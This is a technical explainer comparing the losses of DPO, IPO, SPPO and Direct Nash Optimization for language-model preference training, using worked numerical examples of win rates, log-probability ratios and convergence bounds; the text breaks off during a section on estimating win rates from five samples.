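# Win-rate regression in SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization compared with DPO's logistic loss

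## Preferences, win rates and log-probability ratios

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a large language model, when the model can already write fluent answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge (a person or another model) compares them, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the judgements and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons by minimising a logistic loss.

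Two methods from 2024 start instead from the win rate, which is how often a response beats the model's other responses. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, proposed SPPO, which uses a squared loss to fit the change in each response's probability to its win rate. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, proposed DNO, which fits only the differences between win rates and, in its practical version, uses the DPO loss. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between a preferred and a dispreferred response, so both can become less likely while the loss improves. SPPO's loss instead sets a target for each response. These targets come from game theory and can be derived in an example with three responses.

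### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability based on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

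These products are very small. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The same response has a log-probability of about −139 nats, where the nat is the unit of the natural logarithm. Adding one nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72, and adding 0.69 nats doubles it.

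Training changes probabilities, and all three losses measure the change with the log-probability ratio, or log-ratio for short:

log-ratio of y = log( probability of y under the trained policy / probability of y under the reference policy )

The reference policy is a fixed baseline model. In SPPO and DNO, it is the current model at the start of each training round. A positive log-ratio means the response has become more likely than under the reference policy. Small log-ratios approximately equal the fractional change in probability, so 0.1 nats is a rise of about 10.5%. Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, small changes add up in long responses. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the log-ratio rises by about two nats and the response becomes more than seven times as likely.

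Probabilities sum to one, so the log-ratios of all possible responses cannot all be positive. This barely constrains any particular pair of responses. Their probabilities can both rise or both fall, because the rest of the probability is spread over the many unsampled responses.

### Scores and cycles

The usual way to turn comparisons into something trainable is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score. The probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

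P(y beats y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of y − score of y')))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Reward models in RLHF normally rely on this assumption, and so does the derivation of DPO's loss.

Bradley-Terry is a strong assumption because, among any three responses, the win rates for two pairs determine the win rate for the third. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.8, which are odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A must beat C with odds of 28 to 3, a probability of about 0.903. If the judge actually prefers A to C with probability 0.9, no set of scores reproduces all three probabilities exactly, though one comes very close.

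A general preference function takes two responses and returns the probability that the first beats the second, without giving each response its own score. The only constraint is that P(y beats y') and P(y' beats y) add up to one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) built a training method on such functions, partly because they can contain cycles.

The standard example of a cycle has three equal-sized groups of judges. The first group ranks U over V over W, the second V over W over U, and the third W over U over V. Each judge is consistent, yet U beats V, V beats W and W beats U, each with probability 2/3. No score can match these majorities, because it would have to put U above itself. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, a score that ranks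 every pair the way the majority does exists exactly when there is no cycle. This condition is weaker than Bradley-Terry because the score must match only the direction of each preference, not its strength. A, B and C meet the condition.

Liu and colleagues showed theoretically that if three or more labelers rank responses at random, the probability of at least one preference cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But this only requires one cycle somewhere in a large set. With just three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle.

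Measurements on language-model judges matter more here, since SPPO and DNO both train on model judgments. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models as judges on public preference data and reports an overall intransitivity rate of 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), earlier studies agree that intransitivity is common, varies with the model and the task, and gets worse with weaker judges. Some of it could be noise, since a judge with one underlying score per response will also produce some cycles if its comparisons are subject to random error.

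In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that explanation by giving seven open-weight models the same forced choices many times, varying the wording and the order of the options. In nearly every combination of model and task, no single score plus independent noise could account for the answers. In dilemmas about a runaway car, for example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. These results make it hard to dismiss cycles as noise. However, the models compared jokes, cities, isotopes and people in a dilemma, not rival answers to a user's question, and the study did not measure how often cycles arise in the data these losses train on.

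Scores can mislead even when preferences contain no cycles. Munos and colleagues give an example in which Bradley-Terry holds perfectly. Three responses have scores 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a constraint forces the policy to give the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing those two in that proportion earns an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third, but the third response beats the mixture 50 times in 99. This happens because a very high score can raise an average without limit, whereas a response can never win more than all of its comparisons. The margin of victory is tiny, but it shows that maximising the average score and maximising the win rate are different goals when the policy is restricted. In practice the policy is always restricted, because training penalises distance from the reference.

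### The win rate and the preference game

The win rate of a response is the probability that it beats a fresh sample from the current policy. Let the current policy give A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and keep the preferences from before: A beats B with probability 0.7, A beats C with 0.9, B beats C with 0.8. A response against a copy of itself counts as one half. Then:

- win rate of A = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.64
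- win rate of B = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.46
- win rate of C = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.21

The average of these win rates, weighted by the policy's own probabilities, is 0.32 + 0.138 + 0.042 = 0.5. The average is 1/2 for every policy and every preference function. It equals the probability that the first of two responses drawn independently from the policy beats the second. Swapping the two responses doesn't change their joint distribution, so the second beats the first with the same probability. The two probabilities add up to one, so each is 1/2.

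A win rate is thus a relative measure, and it changes when the policy changes, even if the judge's preferences don't. A Bradley-Terry score has no such reference to the current policy. However, Munos and colleagues proved that if one fits the best Bradley-Terry scores to unlimited comparisons between a policy's own samples, the fitted model reproduces every response's win rate against that policy exactly. It can still get individual pairs wrong. In the cycle of U, V and W, if the policy produces each a third of the time, the fitted scores are all equal. The model correctly gives each response a win rate of one half, but it also gives every pair even odds, when the true odds are two to one.

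With general preferences, there may be no response that beats all the others, so the goal has to be a policy. SPPO and DNO both define this policy as the Nash equilibrium of a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy produces a response to the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that its response beats the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Since the game is symmetric, it has an equilibrium where both players use the same policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy always answers A in the example and mixes U, V and W equally in the cycle. Liu and colleagues showed that, without ties, the equilibrium policy always gives the same response exactly when one response beats each of the others more than half the time.

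### The ideal update

Game theory also supplies a way to approach the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues take it from a classic 1999 algorithm by Freund and Schapire, known as multiplicative weights:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(eta × win rate of y) / Z

The number eta sets the size of the step. The partition function Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. It is the sum, over all responses, of old probability times exp(eta × win rate). Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset et al.) has the same target update but divides the win rate by a constant where SPPO multiplies it by eta. That constant is the beta of the DPO loss, so eta = 1/beta.

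With eta = 1 in the example, Z is 0.5 × 1.896 + 0.3 × 1.584 + 0.2 × 1.234 = 1.670, and log Z is 0.513. Taking logarithms of the update gives the form in which the losses use it:

log-ratio of y = eta × win rate of y − log Z

| Response | Old probability | Win rate | Log-ratio (nats) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.64 | +0.127 | 0.568 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.46 | −0.053 | 0.285 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.21 | −0.303 | 0.148 |

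B becomes less likely even though it beats C four times in five, because the current policy mostly answers A. A response becomes more likely only if its win rate exceeds log Z divided by eta, here 0.513, so one that won exactly half its comparisons would become slightly less likely. For a real model, it is infeasible to sum Z over every possible text, so a method has to either approximate Z or eliminate it. Subtracting B's log-ratio from A's cancels log Z and leaves 0.18 nats, which is exactly the difference between their win rates.

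Rosset and colleagues point out that this formula maximises the new policy's probability of beating the old one, minus beta times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old policy. This divergence is the average log-ratio over the new policy's responses, a standard measure of how far a distribution has moved, and it is never negative. Keeping the old policy would score exactly 1/2, and the maximum can't be lower, so the new policy must beat the old one with probability at least 1/2 plus beta times the divergence. In the example, this guarantees a win rate of at least 51.2%, and the actual rate is 52.5%.

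In the next round the opponent is the updated policy, which is stronger, so the win rates of A, B and C drop to 0.616, 0.431 and 0.188. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the average win rate, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is still one half. A stays above that average, so repeated updates keep raising its probability. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved that when preferences are well ordered like these, the policy ends up giving the top response every time. They also found that when preferences form a symmetric three-way cycle, a policy that starts near the equal mixture but not on it circles the equilibrium indefinitely under the same update.

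That does not contradict Wu and colleagues' convergence theorem for SPPO, because the theorem concerns the average of the policies from all rounds. With T rounds and a step size proportional to 1/√T, the average's distance from equilibrium shrinks at the same rate. Rosset and colleagues also prove their guarantee for an average, but they concede that deploying such a mixture is unrealistic. Their practical algorithm keeps the model from whichever round does best on validation data.

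## What DPO's logistic loss fixes and what it leaves free

The ideal update contains log Z, which nobody can compute for a real model. A year before SPPO and DNO, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the same term by subtraction. Its loss depends on a pair of responses only through the margin, which is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, so neither log-ratio has a target of its own.

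### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

RLHF assigns each response a reward r(y) and looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − beta × KL divergence from the reference policy

The reference policy is normally the model as it stood before preference training, and beta is the price of moving away from it. To find the maximum, define a target policy:

target probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

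Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the target policy:

r(y) = beta × log(target probability of y / reference probability of y) + beta × log Z

Putting this expression for the reward into the objective turns it into

beta × log Z − beta × KL divergence from the target policy

Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore the target policy, which has the same form as the multiplicative-weights update with a reward in place of the win rate.

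Where RLHF goes from a reward to a policy, Rafailov and colleagues went from a policy to a reward. Any policy is the optimum for some reward, namely beta times its log-ratio plus beta × log Z, so one can fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of the chosen response w and the rejected response l:

r(w) − r(l) = (beta × log-ratio of w + beta × log Z) − (beta × log-ratio of l + beta × log Z) = beta × margin

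Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z and it cancels. Recent variants such as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still rely on this step. The policy's implied probability that w beats l is 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × margin)), and DPO minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

DPO loss = log(1 + exp(−beta × margin))

Computing DPO's loss for a pair of responses takes only four log-probabilities, those of the two responses under the trained policy and under the reference policy. At the start of training the two policies are the same, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

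### Hard labels and beta

The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. With beta = 1, it is 0.118 at a margin of 2.08 nats, 0.012 at 4.38 and about 0.00005 at 10. For a single pair with a hard label, meaning a plain record that w won, no finite margin minimises the loss, because the size of its slope, beta / (1 + exp(beta × margin)), shrinks but never reaches zero.

A soft label puts the loss's minimum at a finite margin. Suppose the judge prefers A to C nine times in ten and the loss averages over both verdicts. The loss is then lowest where the implied probability equals 0.9, at a margin of log 9 / beta. That is 2.2 nats for beta = 1 and 22 nats for beta = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. A larger beta therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it is meant to in the RLHF objective.

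Hard labels remove that control. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that if one response always beats another, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of beta. Small samples can produce this even when the judge is far from certain. If the true preference is 0.8, three independent comparisons all favour the better response about half the time, and a single comparison always gives an observed win rate of 0 or 1. In the paper's small simulation, with three responses and one recorded win per pair, all in a consistent order, DPO converged on always giving the top response at every regularisation strength tested.

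RLHF is less prone to this problem, they argue, because its reward model is usually underfitted. It assigns finite rewards where an exact fit to the data would require infinite ones, which keeps the final policy closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024), beta can slow the approach to such an optimum but cannot change where it lies. Since beta multiplies the margin inside the loss, a run with beta = 0.1 needs a margin of 20.8 nats to reach the loss that beta = 1 gives at a margin of 2.08 nats. The larger margin multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about a billion, and the smaller one by about eight. Training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so beta does affect the final model,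 but with hard labels its effect depends on the learning rate and the stopping point.

### Two outcomes with the same loss

Return to the policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let it serve as the reference, with A chosen, C rejected and beta = 1. B does not appear in the training data. Here are two policies that training could produce:

| Policy | A | B | C | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of C | Margin | DPO loss |
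|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A gains | 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.033 | +0.288 | −1.792 | 2.08 | 0.118 |
| B gains | 0.400 | 0.580 | 0.020 | −0.223 | −2.303 | 2.08 | 0.118 |

In the first outcome, probability moves from C to A, as intended. In the second, the chosen response becomes less likely than before training, and B's probability nearly doubles although no comparison favoured it. The two outcomes have the same loss because both log-ratios are 0.511 nats lower in the second. A common shift like this never changes the loss, which depends only on the margin between the log-ratios. If a and b are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, then (a + c) − (b + c) = a − b for any number c.

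Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination. They add that once the margin is wide, the loss does not push the two probabilities back up, however low they have fallen.

With the earlier win rates (0.64 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.21 for C), the first policy beats the reference 57.2% of the time and the second only 52.7%. A policy can also have a lower loss and be worse. If A's probability falls to 0.1, C's falls to 0.0005 and B takes the rest, the loss drops to 0.012, about a tenth of its value in the table, but the policy beats the reference only 47.8% of the time. Training has then made the model worse by the judge's preferences. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to optimise the loss, whatever happens to the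 chosen response.

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknowns. In the example, a margin of 2.08 requires only that A be 20 times as likely as C. Both probabilities can therefore fall together toward zero, but they can rise together only until they add up to one, when A reaches 0.952.

The chosen and rejected responses can both become more likely in training if their probabilities start low. Asadi and colleagues give an example where the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, and a soft label makes 20 to 1 the best ratio between the trained probabilities. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this ratio, though the rejected response is now twice as likely as before. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0002 also satisfy it, with both responses far less likely than before. Softening the label therefore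 stops the margin from growing without limit, but still lets both probabilities rise or fall together.

### Comparisons, normalisation and untrained responses

The derivation began with a unique best policy, but DPO's loss leaves the policy partly undetermined when the data compare only some of the responses.

Three probabilities that sum to one have two degrees of freedom. The comparison of A with C fixes one, which leaves B's probability free. Suppose a comparison of A with B also fixes the margin between them at 0.288 nats. If A's probability is multiplied by k, B's must then be multiplied by 3k/4 and C's by k/8. The new probabilities sum to 0.5k + 0.225k + 0.025k = 0.75k, which equals one only if k = 4/3. The only policy that satisfies both margins therefore assigns 0.667 to A, 0.300 to B and 0.033 to C.

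The same reasoning works for any number of responses, as long as comparisons link them all. Adding c to every log-ratio would multiply the total probability by exp(c), but the total must stay at one, so c must be zero. Rafailov and colleagues use this to show that DPO loses nothing by dropping log Z. The Bradley-Terry model determines rewards only up to a constant per prompt, and normalisation selects exactly one reward from each family of equivalent rewards. Chen and colleagues likewise obtain a single optimum for DPO by assuming that every response has some chance of being compared.

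Guo and colleagues show what the loss looks like under full comparison. Averaged over all pairs from a sampling distribution, the DPO loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms:

- −beta × the average of (win rate of y − 1/2) × log(probability of y), where the win rate is measured against the sampling distribution;
- a regulariser that compares the policy's implied preference for each pair with a fair coin.

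The first term pushes up the probability of each response that wins more than half its comparisons and pushes down the probability of each that wins less. In this form, even DPO has a separate signal for every response, namely its win rate. If all responses can be sampled, the regulariser is zero only when the policy equals the reference. But when it is estimated from a few labelled pairs, it depends only on the margins of those pairs, so it doesn't change if the log-probabilities of all the sampled responses shift by the same amount. The first term doesn't change either, because win rates minus one half average to zero over those responses.

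A typical preference dataset has only two responses per prompt. Normalisation barely constrains the probabilities of that pair, because probability can also shift to or from countless other texts that nobody has compared.

Fisch and colleagues analyze DPO's optima under the assumptions that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own adjustable parameter. The loss then approaches its lowest possible value whenever the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some positive probability, however small. The optimal policies therefore include ones that almost never produce any response from the training data.

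Training does not necessarily find such optima. In the three-response example, give each response its own logit, the unnormalised score that a model converts into a probability. Gradient descent on the DPO loss raises A's logit and lowers C's by the same amount, and leaves B's unchanged. When the margin reaches 2.08, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.792, 0.168 and 0.040. This is a third policy with a loss of 0.118, but here A has gained probability from both B and C. With a single pair and separate logits, the chosen response always becomes more likely.

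A language model uses the same parameters to compute the probabilities of all responses, rather than a separate logit for each, so a step that makes C less likely can also make A less likely if the two are worded alike. Researchers have often measured such falls in trained models, and analyses reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) find that the lost probability tends to shift to whatever was already most likely under the model. The starting model, the shared parameters and the optimiser determine which of the policies with equally low loss training reaches.

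Drawing more samples would not fully solve the problem, because any finite sample leaves some responses out. Guo and colleagues also estimate that generating text takes 10 to 100 times the resources of training on it. They instead treat all the unlabelled responses to a prompt as one combined response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. In the example, this combined response is B. Including it in the regulariser lets normalisation constrain the probabilities again.

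### When the model cannot fit every preference

Full comparison determines the right policy only if the model can represent it. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens when it cannot. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. DPO's derivation allows the policy to be any distribution, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some distributions.

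Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO selects, among the rewards that the network's policies can express, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. These weights make no difference if the network can express the true reward, but otherwise they determine which preferences the model gets wrong.

Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. All three start with equal probability. The policy has a single parameter t, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(t), exp(−t) and 1, so it cannot make the first response more likely without making the second less likely. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first usually wins, so DPO raises t. With beta = 10, t ends up close to 0.1 and the probabilities close to 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The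 best response becomes less likely, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with the same rewards and policy class would have lowered t and increased the average reward. If most comparisons were between the first two responses, DPO would also lower t.

This failure occurs even though the data are unlimited and DPO finds the true minimum of its loss. The starting policy gives each response a one-third chance, and the preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The loss has a single minimum, but it is at the wrong policy. This differs from the common shift, where many policies share the lowest loss and nothing in the loss selects the good ones.

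The argument limits how much one can expect from covering more responses, because the balance of comparisons among them also matters. It is less clear how strongly this affects large models. The example has one parameter for three responses, and the theory is a local approximation that holds when beta is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. Language models have billions of parameters, but the number of possible responses is far larger.

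### A squared loss on the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to stop the margin from growing without bound. They replace the reward in the RLHF objective with the response's win rate against the policy that produced the data, and write tau for the weight of the penalty on moving away from the reference. The derivation above then gives an ideal margin for each pair, equal to the difference between the two responses' win rates divided by tau.

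These win rates are unknown, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that on average one can use single recorded verdicts in their place. Each pair enters the loss in both orders. With the winner first, the target margin is 1/tau, and with the loser first it is zero. Combining the two gives, up to constants:

IPO loss = (margin − 1/(2 × tau))²

IPO's loss has a finite minimum even with hard labels, and tau controls how far the policy moves. In the simulation where DPO always converged on the top response, IPO stayed near the reference when tau was large.

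IPO's loss still leaves the individual probabilities free, as DPO's does, because it too depends only on the margin. With tau set to 0.24, the target margin is 2.08, and both policies in the table have an IPO loss of zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique when the comparisons cover every response that the reference policy can produce. In their counterexample, the data compare only two of three responses, and the loss has infinitely many optima. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raised the same objection, that IPO keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near its reference value but not the probabilities themselves.

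A margin measured relative to the reference policy doesn't guarantee the right ranking either, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows for IPO. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the chosen one and IPO's target margin is 2.08, the loss reaches zero when the rejected response is still 2.5 times as likely.

Asadi and colleagues show that IPO amounts to recording every win as a probability of about 0.62 instead of 1. The logistic loss with that soft label has its minimum at the same margin, so the soft label, not the squared loss, keeps the margin finite.

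Removing the common shift requires a second condition on the pair. Asadi and colleagues add one that ties the two probabilities to their reference values, so that the chosen response's probability must rise and the rejected one's must fall. The simplest version holds their total constant. In the example, the probabilities of A and C must then still add up to 0.7, and since A is 20 times as likely as C, the only solution is 0.667 for A and 0.033 for C. SPPO instead gives each log-ratio its own target, so its squared loss distinguishes the two policies in the table.

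## Fitting each response to its win rate with SPPO

DPO and IPO remove log Z by subtraction, while SPPO keeps a separate equation for each response. Wu and colleagues start from the logarithm of the ideal update, which sets each log-ratio equal to eta × win rate − log Z. They train the policy to satisfy this equation as closely as possible in squared error, on responses sampled from the current policy:

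loss = average of (log-ratio of y − (eta × win rate of y − log Z))²

Log Z is still unknown, so in practice they put eta/2 in its place. A response that wins exactly half its comparisons then has a target of zero, meaning no change:

SPPO loss = average of (log-ratio of y − eta × (win rate of y − 1/2))²

In the running example the win rates are 0.64 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.21 for C. With eta = 1 the targets are +0.14, −0.04 and −0.29 nats. The ideal log-ratios are each 0.013 lower, because the true log Z is 0.513 rather than 0.5.

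At the start of a round every log-ratio is zero, so the initial push on each response is proportional to its target. The loss pushes A up, C down about twice as hard, and B down slightly. Each push weakens as the log-ratio nears its target and reverses if the log-ratio overshoots. DPO, by contrast, always pushes the two log-ratios of a pair in opposite directions with equal force. Wu and colleagues point out that SPPO's gradient has the same form as a policy gradient, the standard reinforcement-learning update, with the win rate as the reward and 1/2 as the baseline. SPPO differs in drawing its samples once per round, while a standard policy-gradient method draws fresh ones at every step.

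The target applies to a whole response and does not specify which tokens' probabilities should change. Exact targets for all possible responses would determine every next-token probability, but training uses only a few sampled responses per prompt, so how the change is divided among the tokens depends on the network.

### One round of training

Wu and colleagues take about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and discard the dataset's responses. They split the prompts into three parts of about 20,000 and use one in each round. The current model writes five responses to each prompt, sampling at temperature 1 without truncating unlikely tokens. The responses therefore come from the model's actual distribution, which is the opponent against which the win rate is defined.

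PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters trained on human preference data, then compares the responses. Given a prompt and two responses, it returns a relative score s, which is positive if it favours the first response. The probability that the first response wins is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, but s is a score for the pair and need not be the difference between two separate scores, so PairRM can express cyclic preferences.

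SPPO estimates a response's win rate by averaging its probabilities of beating each of the five samples, including itself, which counts as one half. Suppose PairRM gives a response probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of beating the other four. Its estimated win rate is (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.7, and its target is 0.2 × eta. Because each response is also compared with itself, every estimate lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

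The algorithm can train on all five responses, but in their experiments Wu and colleagues keep only two per prompt, the ones with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores. This selection uses the relative scores s, whereas the targets use probabilities, so they can give different results. A response with scores of +8, −1, −1 and −1 against the others has an average score of +1, counting zero against itself, but an estimated win rate of only 0.46. It could have the highest average score of the five and still get a negative target.

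Training then minimises the squared loss on the two responses, and the resulting model starts the next round. Wu and colleagues run three rounds, with eta = 1000. Most of the time goes into producing the data. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later replication with Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs, in which each round took about 66 minutes, including 49 for sampling and scoring and 16 for optimisation.

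The method also works outside chat. The open-source library verl, which is used to train language models, includes an SPPO recipe for mathematics problems. According to verl's *Recipe*, SPPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the MATH dataset from 46.6 to 65.6 in the library's own evaluation. There is no DPO run for comparison, so the result does not show which loss works better.

### The same pair under three losses

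To put SPPO next to DPO and IPO, Wu and colleagues simplify it by giving the chosen response a win rate of 1 and the rejected response a win rate of 0. Let a and b be beta times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, with beta = 1/eta. Up to constant factors, the losses for one pair are:

- DPO: log(1 + exp(−(a − b)))
- IPO: (a − b − 1)²
- SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

SPPO has its minimum at a = 1/2 and b = −1/2, where the chosen response has become more likely and the rejected one less likely. With beta = 1, a and b are simply the log-ratios, and the policies from the DPO example have these losses:

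| Policy | A (chosen) | B | C (rejected) | DPO | IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A gains | 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.118 | 1.17 | 1.71 |
| B gains | 0.400 | 0.580 | 0.020 | 0.118 | 1.17 | 3.77 |
| B takes nearly everything | 0.100 | 0.8995 | 0.0005 | 0.012 | 11.4 | 34.6 |
| SPPO's minimum | 0.824 | 0.054 | 0.121 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |

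DPO and IPO each give the second and third policies the same loss because both policies have a margin of 2.08. SPPO gives the policy that favours B more than twice the loss of the one that favours A. Both SPPO losses are higher than the untrained reference's because SPPO's target margin is 1 and both policies overshoot it, mostly by making C too unlikely. The fourth policy loses to the reference more often than it wins, but it has the lowest DPO loss in the table. Its SPPO loss is by far the highest.

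Expanding the squares shows where the difference comes from:

(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² = 1/2 × (a − b − 1)² + 1/2 × (a + b)²

The first term is half the IPO loss. The second is zero only when the chosen response's log-ratio rises by as much as the rejected one's falls. Shifting both log-ratios by the same amount changes only a + b, so only the second term penalises the shift. This term is 1.13 for the policy that favours A and 3.19 for the one that favours B. SPPO's pairwise form is therefore IPO with an added penalty on shared shifts, comparable to the extra condition that Asadi and colleagues add to DPO.

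The penalty does not always keep the pair's probabilities from falling. With the estimated win rates as targets, the loss is (a − 0.14)² + (b + 0.29)², so the targets for a and b sum to −0.15. Lowering a and b by the same amount therefore reduces the loss as long as a + b stays above −0.15. Training may also end before it reaches the targets. If a step that makes the rejected response less likely also pulls the chosen one below its target, the loss pushes the chosen response's probability back up, but the run may end before it recovers.

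Minimizing the simplified loss lowers the probability of B, the response outside the pair, from 0.300 to 0.054, though the data contain no evidence against B. A's log-probability must rise by half a nat, and most of the added probability has to come from B. Using the estimated win rates instead puts A at 0.575 and C at 0.150, which leaves 0.275 for B, close to its ideal value of 0.285. In a real language model, the two targets do not determine how the remaining probability spreads among all the other texts. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that the regression approximates the ideal update only if the sampled responses cover the possibilities well and the network is expressive enough.

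### The convergence guarantee

Wu and colleagues' theorem applies to the loss with exact win rates and the true log Z. It also assumes that the network can represent each ideal update, so that minimising the loss produces the update exactly. Its measure of distance from equilibrium is the average policy's duality gap, and this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The average policy answers each prompt with the model from one of the T rounds, chosen at random.

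The duality gap is the highest win rate any challenger can achieve against the average policy, minus the average policy's lowest win rate against any challenger. At the Nash equilibrium, both are 1/2 and the gap is zero. If the best challenger wins 52% of the time, the average policy wins 48% against it and the gap is 0.04. Reducing the gap to a tenth of its size takes a hundred times as many rounds.

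The proof adapts one by Freund and Schapire, and its main steps use quantities already introduced. Take any fixed challenger and follow its KL divergence from the current policy. In one round the divergence falls by

eta × (challenger's win rate against the current policy) − log Z

Win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, so log Z is at most eta/2 + eta²/8. The policy therefore moves towards any challenger that beats it by a clear enough amount. Since a divergence cannot drop below zero, no challenger can keep winning by that much. Adding up the T rounds gives

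challenger's win rate against the average policy ≤ 1/2 + D / (eta × T) + eta / 8

where D is the challenger's divergence from the starting policy. Both extra terms shrink like 1/√T when eta does, and the best choice of eta makes their sum √(D / 2T).

D can be large for a language model. In the three-response example, a challenger that always answers A has D = log 2, and 35 rounds are enough to limit its win rate to 60%. For a challenger that always gives one particular 200-token response, with a starting log-probability of −139 nats, the same limit requires about 7,000 rounds, while SPPO runs for three. SPPO also keeps eta fixed at 1000, which makes the last term of the bound 125, and its users deploy the model from the last round instead of the average. The theorem gives a reason to imitate the update, but no useful bound on the models that people train.

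*Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) gives a result for the last policy under a stronger assumption. It assumes that each prompt has one best response, whose probability of beating any given opponent exceeds that of every other response by at least a fixed margin. A, B and C satisfy this with a margin of 0.1, since A beats C with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.8. Given enough data, bounded log-ratios and a network that can represent the updates, the final policy then approaches the best response exponentially fast in the number of rounds. At eta = 1, the ideal update would raise A's probability above 99% in fewer than 50 rounds. The assumption rules out cycles, which were the main reason for replacing scores with a game. The paper's experiments use the DPO loss, so they do not test this result on SPPO.

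### Estimating a win rate from five samples

The theorem assumes the win rates are known, but SPPO estimates each one from four opponents. If a response's chance of winning varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over four opponents has a standard error of 0.15, which is larger than the amount by which A's win rate exceeds 50%.

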